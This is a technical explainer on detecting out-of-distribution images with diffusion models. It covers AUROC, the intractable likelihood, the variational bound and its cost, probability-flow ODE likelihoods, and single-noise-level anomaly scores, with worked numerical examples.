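# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with diffusion models: the intractable likelihood, its variational bound and single-term scores

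## Out-of-distribution detection and diffusion models: the background

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Such inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID). For a model trained on photographs of faces, a new face is ID and a traffic sign is OOD. Diffusion models, which include image generators such as Stable Diffusion, are generative models, meaning they learn a distribution from examples and can then produce new samples from it. Because training fits a diffusion model to one kind of data, researchers have tried using it as a detector by measuring how well a new input fits the model and flagging the input if the fit is poor.

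### The detection task

A trained network returns an output for any input of the right shape, and on unfamiliar inputs that output can be confident and wrong. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop treated this as an important source of error in industrial use, with monitoring oil flow in pipelines as his example. Le Lan and Dinh, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2020), point to medical decisions and self-driving cars, where flagging an unfamiliar input lets the user check the result before relying on it.

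Most detectors built on diffusion models are unsupervised. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, call a detector unsupervised if it needs only ID data for training, and supervised if it also needs class labels or sample OOD data. Unsupervised detectors are appealing because they train without OOD examples and so assume nothing about the form OOD inputs will take.

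The detector gives each new input x an anomaly score S(x), where a higher score means that x is more likely OOD, and flags x if the score exceeds a threshold. The builder can set the threshold from ID data alone. For example, choosing a threshold that 95% of held-out ID inputs stay below fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%. This doesn't determine how many OOD inputs the detector will catch. As Le Lan and Dinh point out, infinitely many regions of the input space contain 95% of the ID data, and all of them give the same false-alarm rate. The choice of anomaly score determines which of these regions the detector treats as ID.

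A definition of OOD must also specify how different an input has to be from the training data. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models...*, require low anomaly scores for inputs semantically similar to the training data, and require the OOD data in a test to be semantically dissimilar. They add this requirement because Lily Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that no test on a single input can work against every possible OOD distribution. The intuition is that, whatever inputs a detector accepts, some other distribution produces mostly those inputs.

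### Measuring a detector with AUROC

The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the fraction of OOD inputs flagged against the fraction of ID inputs flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half.

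Suppose three ID inputs get anomaly scores of 1, 2 and 4, and three OOD inputs get 3, 5 and 6. The OOD input at 3 scores higher than two of the ID inputs, and those at 5 and 6 score higher than all three. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in eight of the nine possible OOD-ID pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. A threshold of 4.5 would catch two of the three OOD inputs with no false alarms, while a threshold of 2.5 would catch all three with one false alarm. AUROC takes both thresholds into account but doesn't indicate which one to use.

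An AUROC of 1 means that every OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than every ID input, so some threshold separates them perfectly. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the ranking is no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.1 means that the ID input gets the higher score in nine out of ten pairs of one ID and one OOD input. The score then separates the two kinds of input well but ranks them in the wrong order, and reversing its sign would give an AUROC of 0.9. However, someone who has only ID data cannot tell that the sign needs reversing.

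### The usual test: one image set against another

To compute an AUROC, researchers need OOD inputs after all, at least for the evaluation. The usual practice is to train the model on one public image set and to use the test images of another as the OOD data. Eight image sets recur:

| Image set | What it shows | Usual format |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks | Colour, 32×32 pixels |
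| CIFAR-100 | Similar small photographs in 100 narrower classes | Colour, 32×32 |
| SVHN | House numbers cropped from street photographs | Colour, 32×32 |
| CelebA | Faces of celebrities | Colour, shrunk to 32×32 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Colour, resized to 32×32 |
| ImageNet32 | Photographs of a thousand kinds of object, from the ImageNet collection | Colour, shrunk to 32×32 |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Greyscale, 28×28 |
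| FashionMNIST | Clothes, shoes and bags | Greyscale, 28×28 |

The order of a dataset pair matters because the training set determines which inputs count as in-distribution. Dauncey and colleagues trained a model on each of five datasets (SVHN, CelebA, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32) and tested it on the other four, which gives 20 ordered pairs.

These pairs vary a lot in difficulty, and for some of them it is unclear what a good detector should do. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32 both contain photographs of ordinary things, and Dauncey and colleagues doubt that there is a meaningful boundary between them. Graham and colleagues also used flipped images of the same kind as the training data as OOD data. Their diffusion-based detector, trained on CelebA, reached an AUROC of 0.933 on upside-down faces and 0.503 on mirrored ones. A mirrored face still looks like a normal face, so it's hard to count the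 second score as a failure.

### How a diffusion model works

A diffusion model has a fixed forward process that gradually turns an image into noise, and a reverse process that uses a trained network to turn noise into an image. Most detectors build on the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

The forward process takes T small steps. Step t shrinks the current image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

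x_t = √(1−β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · z_t

z_t is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, with one value for each colour channel of each pixel, and β_t is a small number that the designer fixes in advance. Shrinking x_{t−1} keeps the variance steady. If x_{t−1} has variance 1, then x_t has variance (1−β_t) + β_t = 1.

Nobody has to run these steps one at a time. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, works through the substitution. Putting the first step into the second leaves the clean image x multiplied by √((1−β_1)(1−β_2)), plus two independent Gaussian terms, which add up to a single Gaussian. Continuing to step t gives

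x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t is the product of all the factors (1−β_s) up to step t. This ᾱ_t is the signal share: the fraction of the variance at noise level t that comes from the clean image, when the data have unit variance. The formula makes it possible to jump straight to any noise level with one line of arithmetic and no use of the network.

Ho and colleagues set T = 1000 and increase β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The signal share is then 0.9999 at t = 1, about 0.90 at t = 100, 0.52 at t = 250, 0.08 at t = 500 and 0.00004 at t = 1000, when almost nothing of the image remains.

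The network is trained to predict the noise. Each training step picks a training image, a random noise level t and random noise ε, and computes x_t from the formula above. The network takes x_t and t as input and estimates the noise as ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the noise-prediction error, ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², which is the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate. The same network is used for all noise levels.

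Take one pixel value of 0.5 at t = 250, with a noise draw of −1. The noised value is 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.33. If the network's guess at the noise is −0.9, this value adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the noise-prediction error, and the total runs over all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image. A guess at the noise is also a guess at the clean image, because one can solve the formula for x:

x̂ = (x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t

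In the example, the estimate is about 0.40, while the true value is 0.5. At t = 1, the same error of 0.1 in the predicted noise would change the estimate by only about 0.001. Equal noise-prediction errors can therefore cause very different errors in the estimate at different noise levels.

Generation starts from pure noise x_T and works backwards. At each step the network makes one forward pass (one evaluation of the network), the procedure subtracts part of the predicted noise, and it adds a small amount of fresh noise back:

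x_{t−1} = (x_t − β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1−β_t) + σ_t · z

where z is again standard Gaussian noise and σ_t is a fixed size for it (the last step leaves this noise out). After 1000 such steps, and 1000 forward passes, the result is a new image.

The reverse direction needs a trained network, unlike the forward direction, because it depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Chen explains that, by Bayes' rule, the exact distribution of x_{t−1} given x_t depends on how common each noisy image is overall, which in turn depends on the data distribution. The network has to learn about this distribution from the training images. This is also why a denoiser might be useful for detection, since a network trained on faces has only learned how to remove noise from faces.

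### What survives at each noise level

The more noise an image contains, the more the network must rely on its training to reconstruct it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, examined this in two ways. They first measured the perceptual distance between two noisy copies of the same face, and between noisy copies of two different faces, across 200 random triplets of images. At low noise, the copies of the same face look alike and the different faces look different. As the noise increases, the two distances converge until the distance no longer depends on whether the copies share a source. They then added various levels of noise to images, ran the reverse process from each level, and compared the results with the originals.

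They described the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, ᾱ_t/(1−ᾱ_t), and found three ranges:

- At low noise, with a ratio above 1 (a signal share above one half), the reconstructions are perceptually identical to the originals. The noise has hidden only fine detail, and the network can repair a noisy pixel from its neighbours without any grasp of what the picture shows.
- At middle noise, with a ratio between 0.01 and 1, the reconstruction keeps recognisable content from the original, and the network has to fill in the rest from what it learned in training.
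- At high noise, with a ratio below 0.01, only coarse features such as the overall colour scheme carry over.

On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the two boundaries fall at about t = 260 and t = 675. These figures are only a rough guide for the image sets in the table above, because Choi and colleagues trained their models on 256×256 images. A larger image spreads the same content over more pixels, so the content can survive more noise per pixel. Both boundaries are therefore probably at lower noise levels for 32×32 images.

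Graham and colleagues note that a fully noised input retains no information about the original, so the reverse process produces a new sample. A detector that used only this noise level would provide no information about the input.

### Likelihood and Bishop's proposal

The likelihood of an input x under a model is p(x), the value of the model's probability density at x. A higher likelihood means that the model assigns more probability to a small region around x than to a region of the same size where the density is lower. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the likelihood is not itself a probability. A probability comes from integrating the density over a region, and the density at a single point can be greater than 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, log p(x), because densities over thousands of pixel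 values are far too large or too small to handle directly.

Many generative models learn by maximising the average log-likelihood of the training data. The density must integrate to 1 over all possible inputs, so a model can raise it around the training data only by lowering it elsewhere. It seems to follow that unfamiliar inputs should get low likelihoods.

Following this reasoning, Bishop proposed in 1994 to fit a density model to a network's training inputs and treat a new input as novel if its density is too low. The anomaly score is then S(x) = −log p(x). In Le Lan and Dinh's statement of the decision rule, an input is accepted if its density exceeds a threshold λ, chosen so that the accepted region holds, for example, 95% of the distribution. For a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, λ is about 0.058 and the accepted region runs from −1.96 to 1.96. An input of 0 has density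 0.40 and is accepted, while an input of 3 has density 0.004 and is flagged. In the use that Nalisnick and colleagues describe, a classifier makes no prediction for inputs that the density model flags.

The proposal needs no labels or OOD examples, and it applies to any model that provides a density. A diffusion model defines a density, but its exact value is intractable. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that even generative models with exact likelihoods can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like their training data.

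## Why the exact likelihood is unavailable and what it costs to bound it

Bishop's anomaly score, −log p(x), requires the density that the model assigns to the input. A diffusion model generates an image through a chain of noisy versions, and many chains can lead to the same image. The image's likelihood is a sum over all these chains, which no practical method can compute exactly. Computing a lower bound takes about a thousand forward passes per input. The other main option is to compute the likelihood of a closely related deterministic model, which takes hundreds of passes.

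### The integral over all noisy versions

For a model with T steps, the likelihood of an image x is

p_θ(x) = ∫ p(x_T) · p_θ(x_{T−1} | x_T) ⋯ p_θ(x_1 | x_2) · p_θ(x | x_1) dx_1 ⋯ dx_T

Here p(x_T) is the standard Gaussian noise from which generation starts. Each factor p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) is one reverse step, a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ_t² and a mean that the network computes from x_t. Every factor is easy to calculate for any one chain, but the integral is hard because, for a 32×32 colour image and T = 1000, it runs over 1000 × 3,072 variables, about three million.

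The integral has no closed form because the mean of each reverse step comes from a neural network with many nonlinear layers. If each mean were a linear function of x_t, the integral could be solved algebraically, because linear steps with Gaussian noise combine into a single Gaussian. This is why the forward process, whose steps are linear, reduces to one formula.

Plain sampling fails for a different reason. Generating many chains with the model, stopping each at x_1, and averaging the values of p_θ(x | x_1) gives the correct answer in expectation, but the last step is a very narrow Gaussian. Ho and colleagues scale pixel values to run from −1 to 1, and with σ_1² = β_1 the last step has a standard deviation of only 0.01. Suppose a chain's last Gaussian is centred on an image very like x, off by 0.1 (about 13 grey levels) at each of the 3072 values. The density at x is then lower than for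 a perfect match by a factor of e^(3072 × 0.1² / (2 × 0.01²)), which is e^153,600. Almost the whole integral comes from chains that match x nearly pixel for pixel, and random generation would in practice never produce one.

### Deriving the bound

The forward process does supply chains that belong to x, since it starts from x and adds noise. Let q(x_{1:T} | x) be the density of such a chain, and let p_θ(x_{0:T}) be the product inside the integral, with x_0 = x. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

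p_θ(x) = E_q[w], where w = p_θ(x_{0:T}) / q(x_{1:T} | x)

One can compute w for any single chain, but its average is hard to estimate because w is a product of about a thousand ratios, and rare chains with enormous values dominate the average. Taking the logarithm of w before averaging turns the product into a sum, whose average is much easier to estimate.

This changes the answer, but in a known direction. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For example, if w is 1 or 100 with equal probability, the logarithm of its average is 3.92, while the average of its logarithm is 2.30. Therefore

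log p_θ(x) ≥ E_q[log w]

The right-hand side is the variational bound. The gap between the two sides is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Here it compares the distribution of forward chains from x with that of the chains by which the model would have produced x. This gap matters for detection because it can differ between inputs, so an image with a higher bound than another doesn't necessarily have a higher likelihood.

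Written out, the negative of log w has one entry per step:

−log w = −log p(x_T) − Σ_{t=1}^{T} log [p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) / q(x_t | x_{t−1})]

This form compares a reverse step with a forward step, which is awkward. Ho and colleagues regroup it so that reverse steps face reverse steps. For t > 1, Bayes' rule gives

q(x_t | x_{t−1}) = q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x) · q(x_t | x) / q(x_{t−1} | x)

After this substitution, the factors q(x_t | x) / q(x_{t−1} | x) cancel between neighbouring steps. Only q(x_T | x) survives, because the leftover q(x_1 | x) cancels against the first forward step. Averaging over q then gives

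−E_q[log w] = L_T + Σ_{t=2}^{T} L_{t−1} + L_0

- **L_T** is KL(q(x_T | x) ‖ p(x_T)), the distance between the fully noised input and pure Gaussian noise. It doesn't involve the network. Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.00001 bits per dimension, a unit that divides the negative log-likelihood, in base 2, by the number of pixel values. That is 0.03 bits for a whole CIFAR-10 image, out of a total of more than 11,000.
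- **L_{t−1}** is the average of KL(q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x) ‖ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)). It measures how far the model's reverse step is from the best step available to someone who already has the clean image. It needs one forward pass for each draw of noise.
- **L_0** is the average of −log p_θ(x | x_1), and it measures how well the model recovers the exact pixel values from the least noisy version. It also needs one forward pass. Pixel values are whole numbers, so Ho and colleagues integrate the Gaussian over the width of one grey level, which yields a probability instead of a density.

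The middle terms are computable because the clean image is available. Given x, the exact reverse step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, and the KL divergence between two Gaussians has a simple formula. With a network that predicts noise, it comes to

L_{t−1} = E_ε[ β_t² / (2σ_t²(1−β_t)(1−ᾱ_t)) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ] + constant

Each middle term is a weighted noise-prediction error plus a constant that is the same for every input. If σ_t² = β_t, the weight is about 0.27 at t = 2, 0.010 at t = 100 and 0.005 at t = 250, so an error at the lowest noise levels affects the bound far more than the same error at higher noise levels.

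### What the full bound costs

With T = 1000, one evaluation of the bound takes 1000 forward passes: one for L_0 and 999 for the middle terms. A single draw of noise per term gives an unbiased estimate, and each extra draw per term adds another 1000 passes. The forward formula gives the noised input at any level directly, so the passes don't depend on one another and, unlike the steps of generation, can run in parallel. Running them in parallel takes less time but the same amount of computation.

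Dauncey and colleagues report that a full forward and backward pass through their 1000-step model takes about one minute per input. They need the backward pass because their detector uses the gradient of the likelihood with respect to the network's parameters. A detector that needs only the value of the bound would need less compute, but it would still make a thousand forward passes. At one minute per image, a test set of 10,000 takes almost seven days, and running five models on five such sets would take nearly six months on the same hardware. Dauncey and colleagues therefore keep only L_0, which takes a single pass.

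Using fewer steps is a less drastic way to reduce computation. Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Diffusion Models*, evaluated one CIFAR-10 model with different numbers of steps. The negative of the bound, for which lower is better, was 7.54 bits per dimension with 10 steps, 2.90 with 100, 2.69 with 500 and 2.67 with 1000. Using 100 steps instead of 1000 cuts the number of passes by 90% but loosens the bound by 0.23 bits per dimension, or about 700 bits per image. This wouldn't harm detection if the bound loosened equally for every input, but these averages don't show whether it does.

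### The bound as an integral over noise levels

Kingma and colleagues explain why more steps help. In their form of the bound, each middle term is half the drop in the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) over one step, multiplied by the squared error of the reconstructed image at the noisier end of the step. Each term is therefore the area of a rectangle that overshoots a falling curve, and narrower rectangles overshoot less. With infinitely many steps, the sum becomes the area under the curve:

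½ ∫ E‖x − x̂‖² d(SNR) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² d(log SNR)

Both integrals run from the lowest SNR to the highest, and neither includes the two end terms. The left side integrates the reconstruction error over the SNR. The right side integrates the noise-prediction error over the logarithm of the SNR, because the reconstruction error equals the noise-prediction error divided by the SNR. The noise schedule affects the integral only through the lowest and highest SNR.

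The right-hand form shows more clearly which noise levels the bound depends on. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, log SNR runs from about 9.2 at t = 1 to −10.1 at t = 1000. The low-noise range of Choi, Lee and colleagues, where the noise hides only fine detail, spans 9.2 units of the integral, while their middle range spans only 4.6. The noise-prediction errors also tend to be larger at low noise, where faint noise is hard to distinguish from fine texture. They nearly vanish at very high noise, because the noised image is itself a good estimate of the noise.

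Most of the bound therefore concerns fine detail, and Ho and colleagues found that most of their model's bits describe details too small to see. Kingma and colleagues went further toward fine detail by letting training choose the endpoints of the noise schedule. The highest log SNR ended up at 13.3, where the noise has a standard deviation of about a sixth of one grey level. Their model reached 2.65 bits per dimension with this schedule but stayed above 4 with the schedule of Ho and colleagues. This is a reason to doubt that computing the full bound is worthwhile for detection. A thousand passes give a more accurate likelihood, but much of that accuracy concerns exact pixel values, which may have little to do with whether an image's content is familiar.

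### Estimating the bound from a few random terms

One random term is enough for an unbiased estimate of the bound. Kingma and colleagues pick a noise level at random, compute its term and multiply by the number of terms. If three terms are worth 9, 2 and 1, their sum is 12, and the estimate is 27, 6 or 3 with equal probability, which averages to 12. With K random terms out of T, the multiplier for their sum is T/K.

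The example also shows the drawback, since none of the three possible estimates is close to 12. Kingma and colleagues measured the variance of such estimates for fixed CIFAR-10 images under several noise schedules. All the schedules had the same endpoints, so they gave the same bound on average (2.66 bits per dimension) and differed only in how often each SNR was sampled. The variance was 31.6 (a standard deviation of 5.6 bits per dimension) for Ho and colleagues' linear schedule, stretched to those endpoints, and 0.53 (a standard deviation of 0.7) for a schedule that Kingma and colleagues trained to minimise the variance.

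For comparison, Dauncey and colleagues cite averages of 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on SVHN for another kind of generative model. An estimate with a standard deviation of 5.6 would be too noisy to reveal that difference of about 1.1. If each of the measured estimates used one noise level, as is usual in training, reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 3,200 random levels with the linear schedule, which is more than computing all 1000 terms once. With the trained schedule, it would take about 53 levels.

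Much of this variance comes from giving different inputs different noise levels. A detector can avoid that part by using the same levels for every input. It can even keep just one fixed term, which scores every input at the same noise level but no longer estimates the bound.

Some recent evidence on using a single noise level comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts an image generator to make high-reward images more likely. These methods need to estimate how the adjustment changes the likelihood of each generated image. In *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with six versions of the estimate, combining three ways of weighting the errors with either one noise level or all ten in their schedule. On GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the requested objects,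 counts and colours, one level worked about as well as ten, and they recommend using one by default. The two versions that didn't train stably both used the weighting that follows from the variational bound, and this weighting grows without limit as the noise approaches zero.

I would expect only part of this to carry over to detection.

 

Their training procedure loops over all ten levels, so errors at individual levels can average out over many updates. It also compares two versions of the model on the same noised image, which cancels much of the noise. A detector, however, has to rank different images, often from a single measurement of each.

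### The probability-flow ODE

The other main route avoids the integral over chains by making the process deterministic. With infinitely small steps, the reverse process becomes a stochastic differential equation, which adds fresh noise at every instant. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) pairs it with an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that adds none, the probability-flow ODE. For the noise process of Ho and colleagues, it is

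dx/dt = v(x, t) = −½β(t) · [x − ε_θ(x, t) / √(1−ᾱ_t)]

where β(t) is the continuous version of β_t. The second term in the brackets comes from the log-density gradient, the direction in which noised images become more probable, which the network estimates as −ε_θ / √(1−ᾱ_t). With perfect estimates, the ODE would produce the same distribution as the random process at every noise level.

Each image now has exactly one path to noise, so there is nothing to integrate over except time. What remains is to track how the flow stretches or squeezes the space around the image. If it stretches a small region to twice its volume, the same probability fills twice the space and the density halves. Adding up these changes along the path gives the change-of-variables formula:

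log p(x) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫_0^T div v(x_t, t) dt

To use it, a numerical solver follows the ODE from x up to x_T, adds up the divergence along the way, and evaluates the standard Gaussian density at x_T. The divergence, div v, is the rate at which the flow expands volume. It equals the trace of the Jacobian matrix J, which holds the derivative of each component of v with respect to each pixel value.

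Computing this trace exactly would take about 3,072 backward passes at every step. Hutchinson's method takes one, but adds random error. It uses a random vector z whose entries are +1 or −1 to compute zᵀJz, an unbiased estimate of the trace because the products z_i z_j average to zero unless i = j. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), zᵀJz is 11 if the two signs agree and 5 if they differ, and the average is the trace, 8.

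Computing the likelihood with the ODE takes at least as much computation as computing the bound. In *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-Based Models*, Ai, He and colleagues (2025) say an accurate likelihood requires 100 to 1000 network evaluations and describe results from ten or fewer as vastly inaccurate. With Hutchinson's estimate, each evaluation also involves a backward pass.

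The result, which researchers often call the exact likelihood, is the likelihood of a different model. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, distinguish the distribution that the ODE generates, for which one can evaluate the likelihood, from the one that the random reverse process generates, for which one can only compute a bound. They prove that the two distributions coincide if the network's log-density gradients are exactly those of some diffusion process that ends in the noise from which generation starts, a condition that trained networks only approximate. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that, when the gradients are imperfect, no theorem guarantees that a low training loss keeps the ODE model close to the data.

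The ODE and the variational bound can give noticeably different numbers. For the CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues, the 2020 paper reports 3.28 bits per dimension by the ODE, against bounds of 3.70 and 3.75 for two versions of the model. It attributes the improvement to the ODE likelihood being exact. However, the ODE figure is for pixel values with added uniform noise and the bounds are for the original integer values, so the difference doesn't measure how loose the bound is. The difference is smaller in the results Kingma and colleagues list for the models of Song and colleagues, where the bound gives 2.90 and the ODE 2.80 on CIFAR-10, and the bound gives 3.86 and the ODE 3.76 on ImageNet32.

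### Fewer steps with F2D2

In December 2025, Ai and colleagues introduced F2D2 (fast flow joint distillation), which cuts the number of network evaluations about a hundredfold, to fewer than ten. An ordinary solver needs many small steps because the network gives only the velocity and divergence at the current point. F2D2 trains a network to predict their averages over a long stretch of the path, so one evaluation can replace many steps.

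The network needs an additional output for the divergence, and training uses four losses, two for the velocity and two for the divergence. One divergence loss trains the network to match the true divergence at a single point. In the version built on shortcut models, an existing few-step method, the other divergence loss requires the average divergence over an interval to equal the mean of the averages over its two halves. Applying this requirement to longer and longer intervals teaches the network to take large steps.

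Ai and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, and report likelihoods close to calibrated values as well as good samples. They also used the fast likelihood to improve generation. With one additional backward evaluation, a two-step model scored better on a standard measure of CIFAR-10 sample quality than a 1024-step model of the same size.

F2D2 removes most of the computation per input, but applying it to an existing diffusion model requires further training. Its divergence output is trained only on noised versions of the training data, which doesn't ensure that it is accurate on the unfamiliar inputs a detector must score. An ordinary solver instead computes the divergence of the actual network for any input.

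The table compares the routes for a 1000-step model.

| Route | Quantity obtained | Forward passes per input | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over generated chains | The likelihood, in principle | About 1000 per chain, for an impossible number of chains | Practically every chain contributes nothing |
| Full variational bound | A lower bound on the log-likelihood | 1000 | A gap that can differ between inputs; random noise draws |
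| Bound with 100 steps | A looser lower bound | 100 | As above, plus about 0.23 bits per dimension in the test by Kingma and colleagues |
| K random terms | An unbiased estimate of the bound | K | The gap of the bound; large sampling variance when K is small |
| Probability-flow ODE | The likelihood of a related deterministic model | 100 to 1000, plus backward passes | Solver error; random error in the trace; differences between the two models |
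| F2D2 | A learned approximation to the ODE likelihood | Fewer than 10, after additional training | Errors in the predicted averages, especially on unfamiliar inputs |

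## Computing an anomaly score from one term of the bound

A single term of the bound takes one forward pass to compute. Apart from constants, it is the noise-prediction error that the network was trained to minimise.

### From a KL divergence to a squared error

The term L_{t−1} compares the exact reverse step with the model's, and both are Gaussian. For two Gaussians in D dimensions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and with variances s² and σ² in every dimension, the KL divergence is

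KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²) + (D/2) · [s²/σ² − 1 − log(s²/σ²)]

The second part depends only on the two variances. Ho and colleagues fix both in advance, so this part is the same for every input, and only the distance between the means varies from image to image.

The mean of the exact step is a weighted average of x_t and the clean image x. Writing x in terms of x_t and the noise ε turns it into

μ₁ = (x_t − β_t/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε) / √(1−β_t)

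Ho and colleagues give the model's mean μ₂ the same form, with the network's estimate ε_θ(x_t, t) in place of ε. Both means start from the same noised image, so x_t cancels in the subtraction and only the disagreement about the noise remains:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² = β_t² / ((1−β_t)(1−ᾱ_t)) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Dividing by 2σ_t² and averaging over the noise gives

L_{t−1} = K_t · E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + C_t, where K_t = β_t² / (2σ_t²(1−β_t)(1−ᾱ_t))

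K_t is the weight from the full bound, and C_t is the part that depends only on the variances.

### Equivalent errors at a fixed noise level

K_t is positive and neither constant depends on the input, so at a fixed t the bound term and the noise-prediction error rank inputs in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it is the same for both.

The same holds for the one-step reconstruction error, which is the noise-prediction error divided by the signal-to-noise ratio:

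‖x − x̂‖² = (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this factor rises from 0.0001 at t = 1 to about 12 at t = 500, but it doesn't affect the ranking at any one level. Two detectors that use these two errors at the same level, with the same noise draws, therefore rank inputs identically. This doesn't extend to reconstructions that run the whole reverse process, or to perceptual distances.

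The constants matter once a detector adds terms from several noise levels. Suppose image A has noise-prediction errors of 600 at t = 100 and 300 at t = 250, while image B has 500 and 450. The table shows the total for each image under three weightings, with σ_t² = β_t.

| Weighting | Weight at t = 100 | Weight at t = 250 | Total for A | Total for B | Higher anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
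| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 900 | 950 | B |
| Bound, K_t | 0.0101 | 0.0053 | 7.7 | 7.4 | A |
| Reconstruction, (1−ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t | 0.115 | 0.91 | 341 | 466 | B |

A detector that sums errors over noise levels has therefore made a choice of weights, even if its designers never wrote one down.

### The procedure

Computing a single-term score for an input x takes five steps, with an optional sixth:

1. Choose a noise level t and keep it for every input, including the ID inputs that will set the threshold.
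2. Draw standard Gaussian noise ε with the same shape as x.
3. Form the noised input x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε, after scaling x exactly as in training.
4. Run the network once to get ε_θ(x_t, t).
5. Take S(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² as the anomaly score.
6. For a steadier score, repeat steps 2 to 5 with K draws and average the results, which costs K forward passes.

The procedure needs no retraining or gradients. It works equally well with a network that predicts the clean input rather than the noise, because step 5 can use the reconstruction error in place of the noise-prediction error.

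### The score that Dauncey and colleagues use

Dauncey and colleagues keep the term L_0, which is the average of −log p_θ(x | x_1) and belongs to the lowest noise level, t = 1. It leads to nearly the same formula as the KL divergences in the bound, although it is not one itself. If σ_1² = β_1 and the Gaussian density stands in for its integral over one grey level, L_0 is half the expected noise-prediction error plus a constant. Ho and colleagues note this approximation when they simplify their training objective. The approximation is slightly rough because one grey level is 0.0078 wide on their scale, not much less than the Gaussian's standard deviation of 0.01. The exact L_0 could therefore reverse the ranking of a few pairs of images with similar scores.

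In practice, Dauncey and colleagues drop the constants and define the quantity as ‖ε − ε_θ(x_1, 1)‖, using a single draw of ε. This is the square root of the noise-prediction error. Taking the root doesn't change how single images rank, but it can affect later calculations. For example, averaging several roots is not the same as taking the root of the average error. Their detector also uses the gradient of this quantity with respect to the network's parameters. That gradient equals the gradient of the squared error divided by twice the root, so an image with a large error gets a smaller gradient than the squared error would give it.

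### What a single term measures

A single term is neither a likelihood nor a bound on one, because the variational inequality is guaranteed only for the sum of all the terms. Fixing the level also means that the term no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the bound, which requires drawing the level at random and multiplying the term by a suitable factor. For the CIFAR-10 model with the best samples, Ho and colleagues report 1.97 bits per dimension for L_0 and 1.78 for all the other terms together. L_0 is more than half of the total of 3.75, but treating it as the negative log-likelihood would still be a large error.

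In its integral form, the bound depends on the area under a curve whose height at each noise level is, up to the factor ½, the noise-prediction error at that level. The curves of two images can cross, as they do for A and B in the table, so the image with the higher error at one level can have the lower error at another. A single-term score measures how well the network denoises an input at one noise level. Experiments are needed to determine whether that indicates unfamiliarity, and the answer can differ between levels.

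### Why the noise draw matters most at low noise

An image's score changes with the draw of ε, and at low noise this variation can be large enough to hide the differences between the scores of different images.

Suppose ID inputs have D = 3,072 independent values, each from a standard normal distribution. The noised values then also have variance 1, and the best possible estimate of the noise is √(1−ᾱ_t) · x_t. Its error is

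‖ε − √(1−ᾱ_t) · x_t‖² = ᾱ_t · ‖√ᾱ_t · ε − √(1−ᾱ_t) · x‖²

At t = 1, where ᾱ_t is 0.9999, this comes to roughly

‖ε‖² − 0.02 (ε · x) + 0.0001 ‖x‖²

The first term does not depend on the image. It has mean 3,072 and standard deviation √(2 × 3,072), or about 78. If OOD inputs have twice the variance, so that ‖x‖² is around 6,144 instead of 3,072, the expected error rises by only 0.3. With one independent draw per input, the AUROC is about 0.501. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.3 by averaging would take about 65,000 draws.

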